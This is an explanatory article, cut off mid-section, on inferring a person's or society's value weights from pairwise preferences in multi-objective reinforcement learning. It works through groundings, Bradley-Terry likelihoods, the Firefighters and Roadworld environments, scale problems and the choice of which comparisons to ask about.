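# Learning a society's value weights from pairwise preferences, and how misspecified values distort them

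## Values, trade-offs and rewards with several components

Learning value weights from pairwise preferences is an approach in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people want. A system asks a person which behaviour they prefer in each of many pairs, then infers from the answers how important each of several values, such as safety or comfort, is to that person. The result is a numerical weight for each value. A designer can read these weights and use them to train an AI system that makes the same trade-offs.

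The approach comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where reward is a number that scores what the agent does. Multi-objective reinforcement learning uses several rewards instead of one. Preference-based reinforcement learning derives the reward from people's comparisons, so nobody has to write it by hand. Two recent papers combine these ideas. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) infers the priorities of individual agents. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) infers those of a whole society. Both papers tested their methods only on simulated agents.

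In this literature, a value is an abstract concern that guides choices, such as sustainability. Comparing two car journeys on sustainability requires a way to measure it, for instance by fuel consumption. A *grounding* is a function that provides such measures for a set of values in one domain, scoring how well each behaviour serves each value. *Value weights* are non-negative numbers, summing to one, that represent how much each grounded value counts in a person's choices. The grounding and weights together rank all behaviours from worst to best, and this ranking is the person's *value system*.

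### Decisions, rewards and policies

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a decision problem that unfolds in steps. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and the chosen action. In a model of car travel, each stretch of road can be a state, and the choice of the next stretch at a junction can be an action. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, such as one complete drive. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to every action in every state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Many formulations also use a discount factor to make later rewards count for less.

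In the multi-objective version, each state and action earns a *reward vector*, R(s, a) = (R₁(s, a), …, Rₘ(s, a)), with one component for each of the m values. Adding up each component along a trajectory gives that trajectory's score on each value. A single total would rank any two policies, but a vector of scores often doesn't, since one policy may be faster and the other more comfortable. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual partial ranking, in which one policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the *Pareto front*, and moving between two of them with different scores always lowers the score on at least one value.

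Choosing a point on the Pareto front requires deciding how much each objective matters. *Linear scalarisation* expresses these priorities as weights and turns the reward vector into a single number, the weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + wₘRₘ. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon give the example of a self-driving car whose passenger is on a budget, is in no hurry and has back pain. This passenger gives speed a weight of 0.1, cost saving 0.5 and comfort 0.4. Ahead of a speed bump, braking earns −0.4, 0.4 and 2.1 on the three objectives, and accelerating earns 5, −0.2 and −1. The weighted sums are 1 for braking and 0 for accelerating, so the car should brake. For a passenger with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the same reward vectors would give sums of 0.26 and 2.76, so the car should accelerate. There are other ways to combine the components, and a weighted sum can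 miss points on the Pareto front that some people would prefer.

### A choice between two routes

A small example from Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues shows how weights and scores interact. A traveller can take a short route through a congested city centre or a slightly slower one along a highway. Two values matter, efficiency (a negative score for travel time) and sustainability (a negative score for fuel consumption). Route 1, through the centre, scores (−1.8, −2.0). Route 2, the highway, scores (−2.1, −1.2). The traveller counts efficiency twice as much as sustainability:

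Route 1: 2 × (−1.8) + 1 × (−2.0) = −5.6

Route 2: 2 × (−2.1) + 1 × (−1.2) = −5.4

Route 2 wins even though efficiency counts double and route 1 is more efficient. Route 1's lead of 0.3 on efficiency doubles to 0.6, which is still less than route 2's lead of 0.8 on sustainability. Efficiency would have to count more than about 2.7 times as much as sustainability for route 1 to win. Rescaling the weights to 2/3 and 1/3, so that they sum to one, divides both totals by three and doesn't change their order.

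In a weighted sum, the order of importance among values does not determine a choice alone, because a large gain on a minor value can make up for a small loss on a major one. Some other models apply values strictly in order and use the less important value only to break ties. Under that rule, this traveller would drive through the centre. In a weighted sum, the weights act as rates of exchange, so at 2 to 1 the traveller will give up one unit of efficiency for anything more than two units of sustainability. The meaning of "twice as important" therefore depends on the units of each score, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues urge care on this point.

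The weighted sum can also be calculated step by step. Suppose that route 1 had two stretches of road, with reward vectors (−1.0, −0.8) and (−0.8, −1.2). Each stretch has a weighted reward of −2.8, and together they give −5.6 again. This makes linear scalarisation useful in practice, because it converts a problem with several rewards into an ordinary one with a single reward at each step, which standard learning algorithms can solve.

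### Alignment comparisons and overall comparisons

In the example, the traveller's weights are known from the start, but in practice someone has to find them out. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) notes that questionnaires about values often produce incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match what people do in real life. It recommends inferring priorities from behaviour and from the reasons people give for it.

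One way to use behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour optimal. Its weakness is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe someone who always picks option a when b and c are also on offer. Any reward function that ranks a highest fits these choices, and the choices don't show whether the person would take b over c. Pairwise comparisons let a researcher ask about b and c directly, even when both are mediocre.

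In an *alignment comparison*, a person says which of two trajectories better serves one named value. In an *overall comparison*, the person says which they prefer, all values considered. In the work on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues collect both kinds for the same pair of trajectories and code each answer as 1 for the first trajectory, 0 for the second, or 0.5 for indifference. If route 1 is listed first, the traveller above would answer 1 on efficiency, 0 on sustainability and 0 overall. A traveller who weighted efficiency four times as heavily as sustainability would give the same answers on both values but answer 1 overall, because the routes would total −9.2 and −9.6.

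The two travellers agree on what efficiency and sustainability mean and differ only in how they prioritise them. Overall comparisons alone would not distinguish this from a disagreement about what the words mean. Alignment comparisons provide information about the grounding, which is then used to learn the weights from overall comparisons. Answers are usually related to scores through the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one option is a logistic function of the difference in scores.

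### Why some researchers keep the values apart

Much preference learning uses only overall comparisons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, typically fits one reward to people's preferences without identifying the values behind them. The case for separate rewards goes back in large part to Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018), in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*. They examined ethical, legal and safety-based frameworks for constraining AI systems and found that all of them require decisions to take account of several factors that may conflict. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) restate the argument in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, holding that giving each aspect of alignment its own objective may produce behaviour that is difficult or impossible to obtain from a single reward.

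One benefit of keeping rewards separate is that people can inspect the trade-off. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that has smashed a vase and is asked why it did not swerve. With a single reward, the robot can report only that swerving would have lowered its expected total by 3.451. With separate rewards, it can report that swerving would have brought the risk to the vase close to zero but raised the risk of bumping into the family dog by 0.5 per cent. Unlike the single total, these figures let the owner dispute the robot's prediction and its priorities separately. The robot may have overestimated the danger to the dog, or its estimate may have been right but a harmless bump would have been acceptable to save the vase.

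The other benefit is that people can change the trade-off. An engineer who tunes one combined reward until the behaviour looks acceptable is also deciding, in one of the guide's examples, how much flood risk a region should accept in return for irrigation water. Hayes and colleagues think that decision belongs to the public authority, which could make it better by looking at a range of policies and what each achieves. If the agent has learned such a range in advance, it can switch policies when priorities change, without retraining. Vamplew and colleagues describe an agent of this kind, built by Harland and colleagues, that watches how its user reacts. When the user seems displeased, it apologises, revises its model of the user's preferences and selects a policy that fits them. Vamplew and colleagues also repeat the criticism that, in learning from human feedback, one reward may represent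 the average of a population and neglect minority views.

Researchers disagree about whether rewards need several components. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed in *Reward is Enough* that maximising reward is sufficient to account for all intelligence, natural and artificial. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough*, disputing the assumption that such a reward can be a single number. Once value weights are fixed and the components are combined linearly, the weighted sum is itself an ordinary reward, and an agent that maximises it behaves exactly as it would if someone had written that reward down directly. Separate components therefore add nothing to the behaviour of an agent that serves one person with settled priorities. They are useful because they let people read the trade-off, reuse the same grounding for someone with other priorities, and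 revise the weights later.

Reward vectors also have drawbacks. According to Vamplew and colleagues, most existing multi-objective algorithms are efficient only for a small number of objectives, and most studies use two to four, whereas Schwartz's theory of basic human values, a widely used list from psychology, would require ten. Suitable human feedback is also scarce. Someone must name the values beforehand, and a reward vector has no component for a concern that nobody listed. A single reward fitted to overall preferences can, in principle, capture such a concern.

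### Four tasks

Liscio and colleagues divide the work of inferring values into three processes. *Identification* means finding the values relevant to a context, such as freedom and safety, which conflicted during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Estimation* means determining how each person prioritises those values. *Aggregation* means combining the individual results into a value system for the society. They typically use "value system" to mean a ranking of the values themselves, which differs slightly from its use here for a ranking of behaviours.

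This scheme leaves out grounding. Liscio and colleagues observe that people interpret values differently in different contexts, but none of their three processes outputs a measure of alignment, and the list of values goes straight to estimation. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that value inference does not cover learning how well particular decisions serve a value. In the two-route example, the labels "efficiency" and "sustainability" alone would provide no scores for the weights to multiply, so no amount of data on the traveller's choices would yield the ratio 2 to 1. The same label can also be measured in different ways. "Fairness" at work could mean balanced give and take between colleagues or an equal distribution of the workload, and the two can favour different schedules.

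Grounding is thus a fourth task, between identification and estimation. The last task, dealing with a population, has more than one form. Aggregation in the strict sense produces a single consensus, but Liscio and colleagues caution that where people cluster around different priorities, it may represent none of them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead describe the population with one value system for each cluster. Their *value system of a society* consists of a shared grounding, a set of value systems and an assignment of each person to one of those systems.

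### From value labels to behaviour

The tasks form a sequence that ends with training a policy, and each task's output is an input to a later one. At every step, the model can differ from the values, measures or form of trade-off that people actually use. This mismatch is called *misspecification*.

| Step | Input | Output | How an error can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the values | Behaviour, stated reasons, discussion with those affected | A list of value labels | The list omits a concern that guides people's choices |
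| Ground them | The labels and alignment comparisons | A reward vector | A score tracks something other than the value, or people disagree about its meaning |
| Estimate weights | The reward vector and one person's overall comparisons | That person's value weights | The person does not trade values off by a weighted sum, or answers carelessly |
| Describe the population | The comparisons of many people | Groups, each with its own weights | A group's weights fit some of its members badly |
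| Learn behaviour | The reward vector, a group's weights and the environment | A policy | The agent reaches situations that the comparisons did not cover |

The source of an error in estimated value weights is rarely obvious. Liscio and colleagues imagine a citizen, Amber, whose estimated value system differs noticeably from that of her society. The list of values may omit something she cares about, the system may have misread her behaviour, or she may dispute that she differs from the others at all. There may also be a grounding error, in which the score for "safety" does not measure what Amber means by safety. We cannot tell which of these happened from the weights alone. They always sum to one, so the total is the same even when a concern is missing from the list.

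## How a named value becomes a measurable reward

The two main ways to ground a value such as professionalism or comfort are for designers to write the scores themselves or for an algorithm to learn them from alignment comparisons. Both methods produce a reward vector, and both involve choices about units that affect what the value weights mean.

### Rewards written by designers

*Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir, describes a general method for writing value rewards by hand. For each value, a designer writes an alignment function that takes a state, an action and the resulting state and returns a number between −1 and 1. The number is positive if the step promotes the value, negative if it demotes the value, and zero if it has no effect. The paper proves that these functions can serve directly as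 the reward vector of a multi-objective decision process, provided that the next state depends only on the present state and action. An algorithm can then compute the Pareto front for decision-makers to choose from. The method is intended for organisations such as fire departments, which often have written codes of ethics but find them difficult to apply.

The designer must also decide how to combine the scores of single steps into a score for a whole trajectory. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues average them for trajectories of finite length, whereas Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues sum them. The two rules can rank trajectories differently when their lengths differ. Ten steps worth 0.5 each average 0.5 and sum to 5, while fifty steps worth 0.2 each average 0.2 and sum to 10. The shorter trajectory is therefore better aligned if scores are averaged, but worse if they are summed.

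Hand-written rewards can encode norms as well as values. As Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe it, an agent that Rodríguez-Soto and co-authors presented in papers from 2022 and 2026 pursues its own goal while obeying given norms and a set of values in a fixed order of importance. Its designers expressed both the values and the enforcement of the norms as rewards.

Writing scores by hand requires no training data, and anyone can inspect the result. However, the designer has to turn a loose idea into exact numbers for every situation the agent may meet.

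### The Firefighters environment

*Instilling Organisational Values in Firefighters through Simulation-Based Training* (Osman, Rodriguez-Soto and Sabater-Mir, 2025) proposes a framework for building a fire department's values into simulated training. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues test their learning methods on a simplified firefighting scenario from this work, set in a burning high-rise building. Five features describe each state: fire intensity (five levels, from none to severe), occupancy (0 to 4), whether the equipment is ready, whether knowledge of the building and fire is good or poor, and the firefighter's health (four levels, from perfect to incapacitated). This gives 400 states, and the firefighter has the same five actions in each.

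The environment has two values. Professionalism means following good firefighting practice, for example by containing a fire only with adequate equipment. Proximity means trying to save as many lives as possible, even under hard conditions. The designers scored each action on both values as follows:

| Action | Condition | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate occupants | People remain inside | 1 − 0.2 × fire intensity − 0.1 × knowledge | 1.0 |
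| Contain the fire | The fire is burning | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Suppress the fire aggressively | The fire is burning and equipment is ready | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Suppress the fire aggressively | The fire is burning and equipment is not ready | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Prepare equipment | Equipment is not ready | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Update knowledge | Knowledge is poor | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Any action with nothing left to do, such as evacuating an empty building | | −1.0 | −1.0 |
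| Any action that leaves the firefighter incapacitated | | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Actions also change the state. An evacuation lowers occupancy by one level, containment lowers fire intensity by one, and aggressive suppression lowers it by two. The firefighter loses one level of health when suppressing an intense fire if either ready equipment or good knowledge is lacking, but when evacuating only if both are lacking.

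Suppose the fire is at level 3, people are inside, the equipment is not ready and knowledge is poor. Evacuation then scores 0.4 on professionalism and 1.0 on proximity, containment scores 0.8 and 0.2, and updating knowledge scores 1.0 and −0.5. If we count only the next step, evacuation is best when professionalism's weight is below about 0.67, containment is best between 0.67 and 0.78, and updating knowledge is best above that. An agent that plans ahead would also consider the injury that evacuation causes in this state.

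These thresholds depend on numbers that the designers chose, which have varied. In their work on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give aggressive suppression a proximity score of 0.7 instead of 0.5. When the equipment is ready and only one step is counted, suppression beats containment for any professionalism weight below 0.6 if the score is 0.5, and below about 0.71 if it is 0.7. A firefighter with a weight of 0.65 would therefore contain the fire under the 0.5 score and suppress it under the 0.7 score, although the value labels are the same.

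### A formula that contradicts its description

The formula for evacuation appears to contain a mistake. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues write that evacuation may fit professionalism poorly when the fire is intense and the firefighter knows little about the building, because it puts the firefighter's life at risk. The formula correctly lowers the score as the fire grows. But it also subtracts 0.1 × knowledge, which penalises ignorance only if the environment uses higher numbers for less knowledge.

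The other rules show that 1 means good knowledge, because updating knowledge changes the variable from 0 to 1 and earns a reward only when the variable is 0. At fire level 3, a poorly informed evacuation scores 0.4 on professionalism and a well-informed one scores 0.3, the reverse of what the text describes. The tables in the work on societies contain the same formula and coding. Subtracting 0.1 × (1 − knowledge) instead would match the description.

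The practical effect is probably small, because the difference is only 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1 and updating poor knowledge earns a full 1.0 on professionalism. The model also accounts for the danger to an ill-informed firefighter through injuries. Still, a hand-written grounding can depart from its description even in a small environment with two values and a page of rules. A similar mistake may affect the equipment, which becomes unready if the firefighter evacuates or suppresses at fire intensity 5. If the five intensity levels start at 0 for no fire, the scale stops at 4 and the rule never applies.

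### Learning scores from graded comparisons

One way to turn a named value into a reward is to fit a reward function to people's judgments of which option better aligns with that value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do this separately for each value on a given list. They assume that people in the domain broadly agree on what the value labels mean, which isn't true in some societies.

Their method needs to know how much better one trajectory is, as well as which is better. Each comparison therefore has a graded label y between 0 and 1. If A(τ) is the alignment of trajectory τ with the value, the label for a pair τ and τ′ is

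y = exp A(τ) / (exp A(τ) + exp A(τ′)).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, but here y is a fixed measure of how much the alignment differs, not a probability. A label of 0.5 means equal alignment, and a label close to 1 means that τ is far better aligned.

In the earlier example, the city route scores 0.3 higher than the highway on efficiency, which gives a label of about 0.57, and 0.8 lower on sustainability, which gives about 0.31. The calculation can be reversed, since the logarithm of y / (1 − y) equals the difference in alignment. The label therefore gives the size of the difference as well as which route is better.

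A neural network then proposes a reward for each step. Summing its rewards along both trajectories and applying the same formula gives a predicted label p. Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, the average over all comparisons of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

For a given y, the loss is lowest when p equals y. With the efficiency label of 0.57, the loss is about 0.68 for a prediction of 0.57, 1.04 for 0.9, and 0.69 for 0.5. The loss therefore increases both when the network exaggerates a difference and when it misses one.

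People may find such labels hard to give. Someone who reports 0.6 instead of 0.57 raises the implied difference from 0.3 to about 0.4. The problem is worse near the ends of the scale, where differences of 5 and 7 correspond to labels of about 0.993 and 0.999. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest an easier substitute, which is to have people rate each trajectory from 1 to some maximum and use the ratings in place of the alignments in the formula. Ratings of 4 and 2 would give a label of 0.88. If the same person used a scale twice as long and answered 8 and 4, the label would be 0.98, so the length of the rating scale affects the units of the learned reward.

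### What the three propositions guarantee

The paper proves three results about this method. Proposition 1 is that, for every trajectory in the training data, the learned score equals the true score plus a constant. This holds when the labels follow the formula exactly, the network can represent the true reward, and training reaches the minimum of the loss. The comparisons must also connect every pair of trajectories, either directly or through other trajectories.

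This follows because, at the minimum, each predicted label equals the given label, so the learned and true score differences between the two trajectories are equal. If the learned score of one trajectory is 3 too high, the score of any trajectory compared with it must also be 3 too high, and so must every other score along the chain of comparisons. Without a chain, the data could split into two groups whose scores are off by different constants, and the comparisons would not determine how a trajectory in one group ranks against a trajectory in the other.

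Proposition 2 gives a condition under which errors are harmless once the values have been combined. If the true score on each value equals the learned score multiplied by a positive number b, plus a constant, then both sets of scores rank every pair of trajectories identically under every weighted sum. The constants may differ between values, but b must be the same for all of them. The constants then cancel in each comparison, and b scales every difference equally. Proposition 1 meets this condition with b equal to 1, because graded labels fix the size of each difference.

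Both results concern a limited set of trajectories. If all the trajectories in the data have 50 steps, adding 0.1 to the reward of every step raises every total by 5 and doesn't change the labels. If the trajectories had different lengths, the added 0.1 per step would favour the longer ones.

Proposition 3 shows that comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories are enough to recover the true reward exactly everywhere, provided that both the true and the learned reward are weighted sums of p known features of each step. The trajectories are well chosen if their feature totals, with a column of ones added, form a matrix of full rank, meaning that no trajectory's row is redundant. With three features, such as fuel, discomfort and time, four trips could suffice. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that people usually don't know whether the reward has this form or which trajectories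 to choose, so a real dataset should be much larger.

### How well the method recovers a known grounding

The method's two test environments were Firefighters and Roadworld, a route-choice environment with 714 road segments based on part of Shanghai's network. Roadworld's three values are sustainability (negative fuel consumption), comfort (a negative cost that is higher on faster roads) and efficiency (negative travel time). In both environments, the designers' rewards were the ground truth that the algorithm had to recover.

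Training used 10,000 comparisons from a pool of 9,000 trajectories in Firefighters, and 7,000 comparisons from a pool of 2,500 trajectories in Roadworld. Each value had its own network, and every experiment ran 10 times with different random seeds. The evaluation used 1,000 random pairs of trajectories to check whether the true and learned groundings ranked each pair the same way under various value weights, treating totals within 0.04 of each other as ties. Agreement was 100% in Roadworld for all ten sets of weights. In Firefighters, it ranged from 98.7% when only proximity counted to 99.5% when only professionalism counted.

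The perfect result in Roadworld is unsurprising, because the network received fuel consumption, discomfort and travel time as inputs, and the true reward for each value was one of these three. The network only had to learn which one. Firefighters is a harder test because an action's score depends on the situation, and the authors attribute the less accurate fit to these situation-dependent scoring rules. Even there, the pool contained up to 450,000 steps for an environment with 2,000 combinations of state and action, far more coverage than most real domains would allow.

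The labels came from the known rewards, so the tests support the claim that the method can recover a grounding from exact and plentiful labels. They don't show how well it works when labels are rough, inconsistent or few. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues name limited data as a drawback, since comparisons take human experts' time. They have tried a similar framework on real data, using answers without grades, but only for decisions that don't involve a sequence of steps.

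### Units and the exchange rate between values

In their work on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use ungraded answers, which record which of two trajectories better satisfies a value but not by how much. These are easier to collect than graded answers. They can rank trajectories on one value, but they don't determine how much of one value is worth a given amount of another.

The two routes show why this matters. With efficiency weighted 2 to 1 over sustainability, the highway won by −5.4 to −5.6. Now double the efficiency scores, as if someone had switched from hours to half-hours. They become −3.6 and −4.2, and the city route is still the more efficient one, so every ordinal answer about efficiency stays the same. But the totals change:

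City route: 2 × (−3.6) + 1 × (−2.0) = −9.2

Highway: 2 × (−4.2) + 1 × (−1.2) = −9.6

The traveller now takes the city route. Doubling both scores would have given −11.2 and −10.8 without changing the choice, in line with Proposition 2.

A method that infers the weights after the change can compensate. With the doubled efficiency scores, weights of 1 to 1 again give −5.6 and −5.4 and predict the original choice. Scaled to sum to one, the traveller's weights change from 2/3 and 1/3 to 1/2 and 1/2, although the traveller's priorities and behaviour stay the same. Overall comparisons depend on each value's weight multiplied by the scale of its score, so a method cannot infer the weight and the scale separately from those comparisons. The equal weights result from the units used, and don't show that the traveller cares equally about both values. Copying weights from one grounding to another is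 equally risky.

Ordinal answers contain some information about distances within a single value because a trajectory's score is a sum. If a passenger finds one stretch of main road less comfortable than two residential streets but more comfortable than three, the stretch is between two and three times as uncomfortable as one residential street. Alignment comparisons can't relate comfort to efficiency this way because each one concerns a single value.

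Something in the learning procedure must therefore set the scale. If an ordinal label is 1, the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the network increases the difference between the two trajectories' rewards, so the loss alone sets no limit. The work on societies replaces labels of 0 and 1 with 0.1 and 0.9 to avoid overfitting. A label of 0.9 sets a target difference of about 2.2 for every strict preference, however slight or strong. The network can't meet all these targets at once. If it places one trajectory 2.2 above a second and the second 2.2 above a third, the first and third are 4.4 apart, although their target is also 2.2. The resulting scale is a compromise that depends partly on which pairs people compared.

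Bounds on the network's output also affect how values compare. In Firefighters, the last layer keeps each step's reward between −1 and 1. This suits the environment because the true rewards have the same range, but nobody knows the true range for a real value. In a second environment, about a car, learned rewards are cut off at −100 and 100. A common bound limits how much the scales can differ, but it doesn't make one unit of professionalism worth one unit of proximity. In the Firefighters table, the highest professionalism score goes to updating poor knowledge and the highest proximity score to evacuating people. Equal weights then treat the professionalism of updating poor knowledge as worth as much as the proximity of evacuating people. Some people might accept this exchange rate, but it comes from ending both scales at 1.

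Roadworld normalises each feature by dividing it by its total on the most costly path. This puts the values on similar scales, but it makes the exchange rate between them depend on the available options. Suppose we divide the scores of the two routes by the worst score on each value, 2.1 for efficiency and 2.0 for sustainability. At weights of 2 to 1, the city route totals about −2.71 and the highway −2.60, so the highway scores higher. Then a third route opens that is as slow as the highway and uses 4.0 units of fuel. No sensible traveller would take it, but it doubles the divisor for sustainability. The totals become about −2.21 for the city route and −2.30 for the highway, so the city route now scores higher. A fixed reference point, recorded with the weights, would prevent this.

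### Whether a score captures the named value

A grounding can have consistent units and still measure the wrong thing. In measurement theory, this is a question of *construct validity*. Professionalism is a construct, an abstract property that researchers infer from observable signs, and the score is valid to the extent that it measures that property. No single test can establish this, so researchers gather several kinds of evidence.

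One check is whether the measure looks plausible to people who know the subject. The evacuation formula fails this check because it gives a higher professionalism score when the crew knows less about the building, and few firefighters would agree with that. Another is whether the measure covers all the important parts of the construct. Roadworld's comfort score depends only on the type and length of each road, with main roads reducing comfort thirty times as much per unit of length as residential streets. It doesn't include sharp turns, poor surfaces or stop-start traffic. Researchers also check whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same construct and can be distinguished from measures of different constructs. Fuel consumption and travel time often rise and fall together in Roadworld, which makes it hard to show that the sustainability score reflects something other than efficiency.

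The agreement figures of 98% and 100% measure how closely the learned scores match the designers' scores, including any mistakes in them, so they are not evidence of construct validity. A network that learned the Firefighters grounding perfectly would also learn to favour ill-informed evacuations, and the mistake would be harder to find in its parameters than in a printed formula.

Learning from people's judgements can help, because they provide evidence about the value that a designer's formula lacks. But the choice of people, examples and features can still introduce errors. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that a learned score may link a value to the wrong attribute because of a chance correlation in the data or a biased selection of people. The score also can't respond to anything missing from its inputs. If road surface is not among the features, the network can't learn exactly how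 it affects comfort, however many comparisons are used.

Designers can combine the two routes by writing a score and then testing it against people's judgements. The most informative pairs of trajectories differ in a single respect. For the Firefighters grounding, a pair could be two evacuations from the same fire that differ only in whether the crew knows the building. If experienced firefighters judged the informed crew's evacuation more professional, that would contradict the formula.

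## Inferring one person's weights from pairwise comparisons

With the grounding fixed, every trajectory has a known score on each value, and only the value weights remain unknown. The usual way to infer them from a person's overall comparisons is to calculate how probable each answer would be for given weights, then look for the weights that make the person's actual answers most probable.

### The likelihood of a set of answers

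Suppose that a person compares trajectories A and B. Let d be the difference between their total scores, with one component for each value, so that d₁ is A's lead on value 1. The weighted sum w · d = w₁d₁ + … + wₘdₘ is A's overall lead for someone with weights w. In the Bradley-Terry model, this person prefers A with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w · d)).

The noise parameter β, a positive number, sets how quickly the probability moves from 0.5 towards 1 as A's lead grows. When β is high, the person almost always picks the option with the higher total, and when it is near zero, the answers are close to coin flips.

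For a single answer, with y = 1 for A and y = 0 for B, the log-likelihood is the cross-entropy loss used to learn a grounding, with the sign reversed:

y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p).

Here the scores stay fixed, and the algorithm looks for the weights that maximise the total over all the answers. The gradient, which is the direction in which a change of weights raises the log-likelihood fastest, is

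g = β Σ (y − p) d.

An answer that the model predicted with 99% confidence barely changes the weights, while a surprising answer shifts weight towards the values on which the chosen option scored higher.

Following this gradient directly could produce negative weights, or weights that don't sum to one. In their work on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues avoid this with a softmax. The algorithm adjusts one unrestricted number ωₖ for each value and calculates the weights from these numbers:

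wₖ = exp(ωₖ) / (exp(ω₁) + … + exp(ωₘ)).

The softmax keeps every weight positive because exponentials are always positive, and it makes the weights sum to one by dividing by their total. The gradient for ωₖ is wₖ(gₖ − w · g), so a value gains weight only if its gradient gₖ exceeds the weighted average w · g. A softmax weight can approach zero but never reach it, so a person who is indifferent to a value still gets a tiny positive weight for it.

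For the traveller who prefers the highway to the city route, suppose the search starts from equal weights with β = 1. The city route leads by 0.3 on efficiency and trails by 0.8 on sustainability, so it has a 44% chance of being chosen. The traveller's answer produces a gradient of −0.13 for efficiency and 0.35 for sustainability. After accounting for the softmax, the gradients for the two underlying numbers are −0.12 and 0.12. If this were the only answer, the search would continue until sustainability had nearly all the weight, because the answer sets an upper limit on efficiency's weight but no lower limit.

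### What a pair of answers reveals

Now suppose that someone prefers one unit of value 1 to 1.5 units of value 2, but prefers 3 units of value 2 to one unit of value 1. If the answers contain no noise, they imply that

w₁ > 1.5 (1 − w₁), so w₁ > 0.60, and

w₁ < 3 (1 − w₁), so w₁ < 0.75.

Each answer shows whether the person's exchange rate between the values is above or below the rate the pair offers. The least this person would accept for one unit of value 1 is between 1.5 and 3 units of value 2. Any weight on value 1 between 0.60 and 0.75 fits both answers equally well, and only a pair that offers a rate between 1.5 and 3 can narrow the estimate.

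When one option in a pair is better on every value, there is no trade-off, so the choice doesn't distinguish one set of weights from another. For example, if A leads by 2 units on value 1 and by 1 unit on value 2, its overall lead is 2w₁ + w₂, which is positive for all permitted weights. Everyone who wants more of both values should therefore choose A.

Under the logistic formula with β = 1, however, the predicted probability of choosing A in this pair rises from 73% when only value 2 counts to 88% when only value 1 counts. An algorithm would therefore treat a choice of A as weak evidence that the person puts weight on value 1. That evidence depends entirely on the exact shape of the noise, and it disappears if A's lead is the same on both values. Such pairs are more useful for checking attention, since a person who often picks the option that is worse on every value is either answering carelessly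 or acting on some other concern.

### The noise parameter

The choice of β can change the estimated weights as well as the model's confidence in them. For the two answers above, the most likely first weight is about 0.57 if β is 1, 0.68 if β is 10, and close to 0.69 if β is very large. The first estimate lies outside the range of 0.60 to 0.75. It implies that the person would rather have 1.5 units of value 2 than one unit of value 1, which contradicts one of their answers.

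This happens because mistakes are common under a model with β = 1 when totals are close. Fitting the pair with 3 units, where a change of weight has a larger effect on the totals, therefore improves the overall fit more than getting both answers right. With a large β, misfitting either answer makes the overall fit much worse, so the estimate gives both preferences the same margin.

Data can determine β if the person's answers are somewhat inconsistent. When one option scores 1 point higher than the other, someone who chooses it 73% of the time has a β of about 1, and someone who chooses it 95% of the time has a β of about 2.9. But if some set of weights explains every answer, raising β always improves the fit, so the likelihood puts no upper limit on β.

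Doubling all the scores has the same effect as doubling β. The societies model of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues has no separate β, so the scale of the learned rewards determines how consistent the predicted answers are. This is safe only if that scale suits the people whose answers are being modelled.

### Choosing the next question

Human answers take time and effort, so it matters which pairs a system presents. In the example, the first weight lies between 0.60 and 0.75. At the midpoint, 0.675, one unit of value 1 is worth about 2.1 units of value 2. Asking whether the person would make that trade would halve the range whichever way they answered, and five questions chosen this way would narrow it to less than 0.005. Asking whether they would trade one unit of value 1 for 5 units of value 2 would add no information, because their earlier answers already imply that they would.

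With more values, the plausible weights form a region with several dimensions, and each pair of options divides it along the weights at which the two options tie. A good question cuts the region into parts of similar size. To handle noisy answers, a system can keep a *posterior distribution*, which assigns a probability to each possible set of weights given the answers so far. The system starts from a prior distribution and multiplies it by the likelihood of each new answer.

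Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, use the posterior to select pairs by a rule known as volume removal. For each candidate pair, the algorithm calculates

min( E[1 − p], E[p] ),

where p is the probability that the person prefers A and E is the average over the posterior. The first term is the share of the posterior that the answer "A" would remove, and the second is the share that "B" would remove. The algorithm picks the pair for which the smaller share is largest. When answers are reliable, a pair in which A wins on every value scores close to zero, because the answer "A" removes almost nothing.

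The rule gives two identical trajectories the highest possible score, 0.5, because p is 0.5 for all weights, even though the answer would be pure noise. It also overrates pairs that nearly tie under all plausible weights. An alternative rule, *information gain*, measures how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights. It gives identical trajectories a score of zero because the weights don't affect the probability of either answer.

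### MORAL

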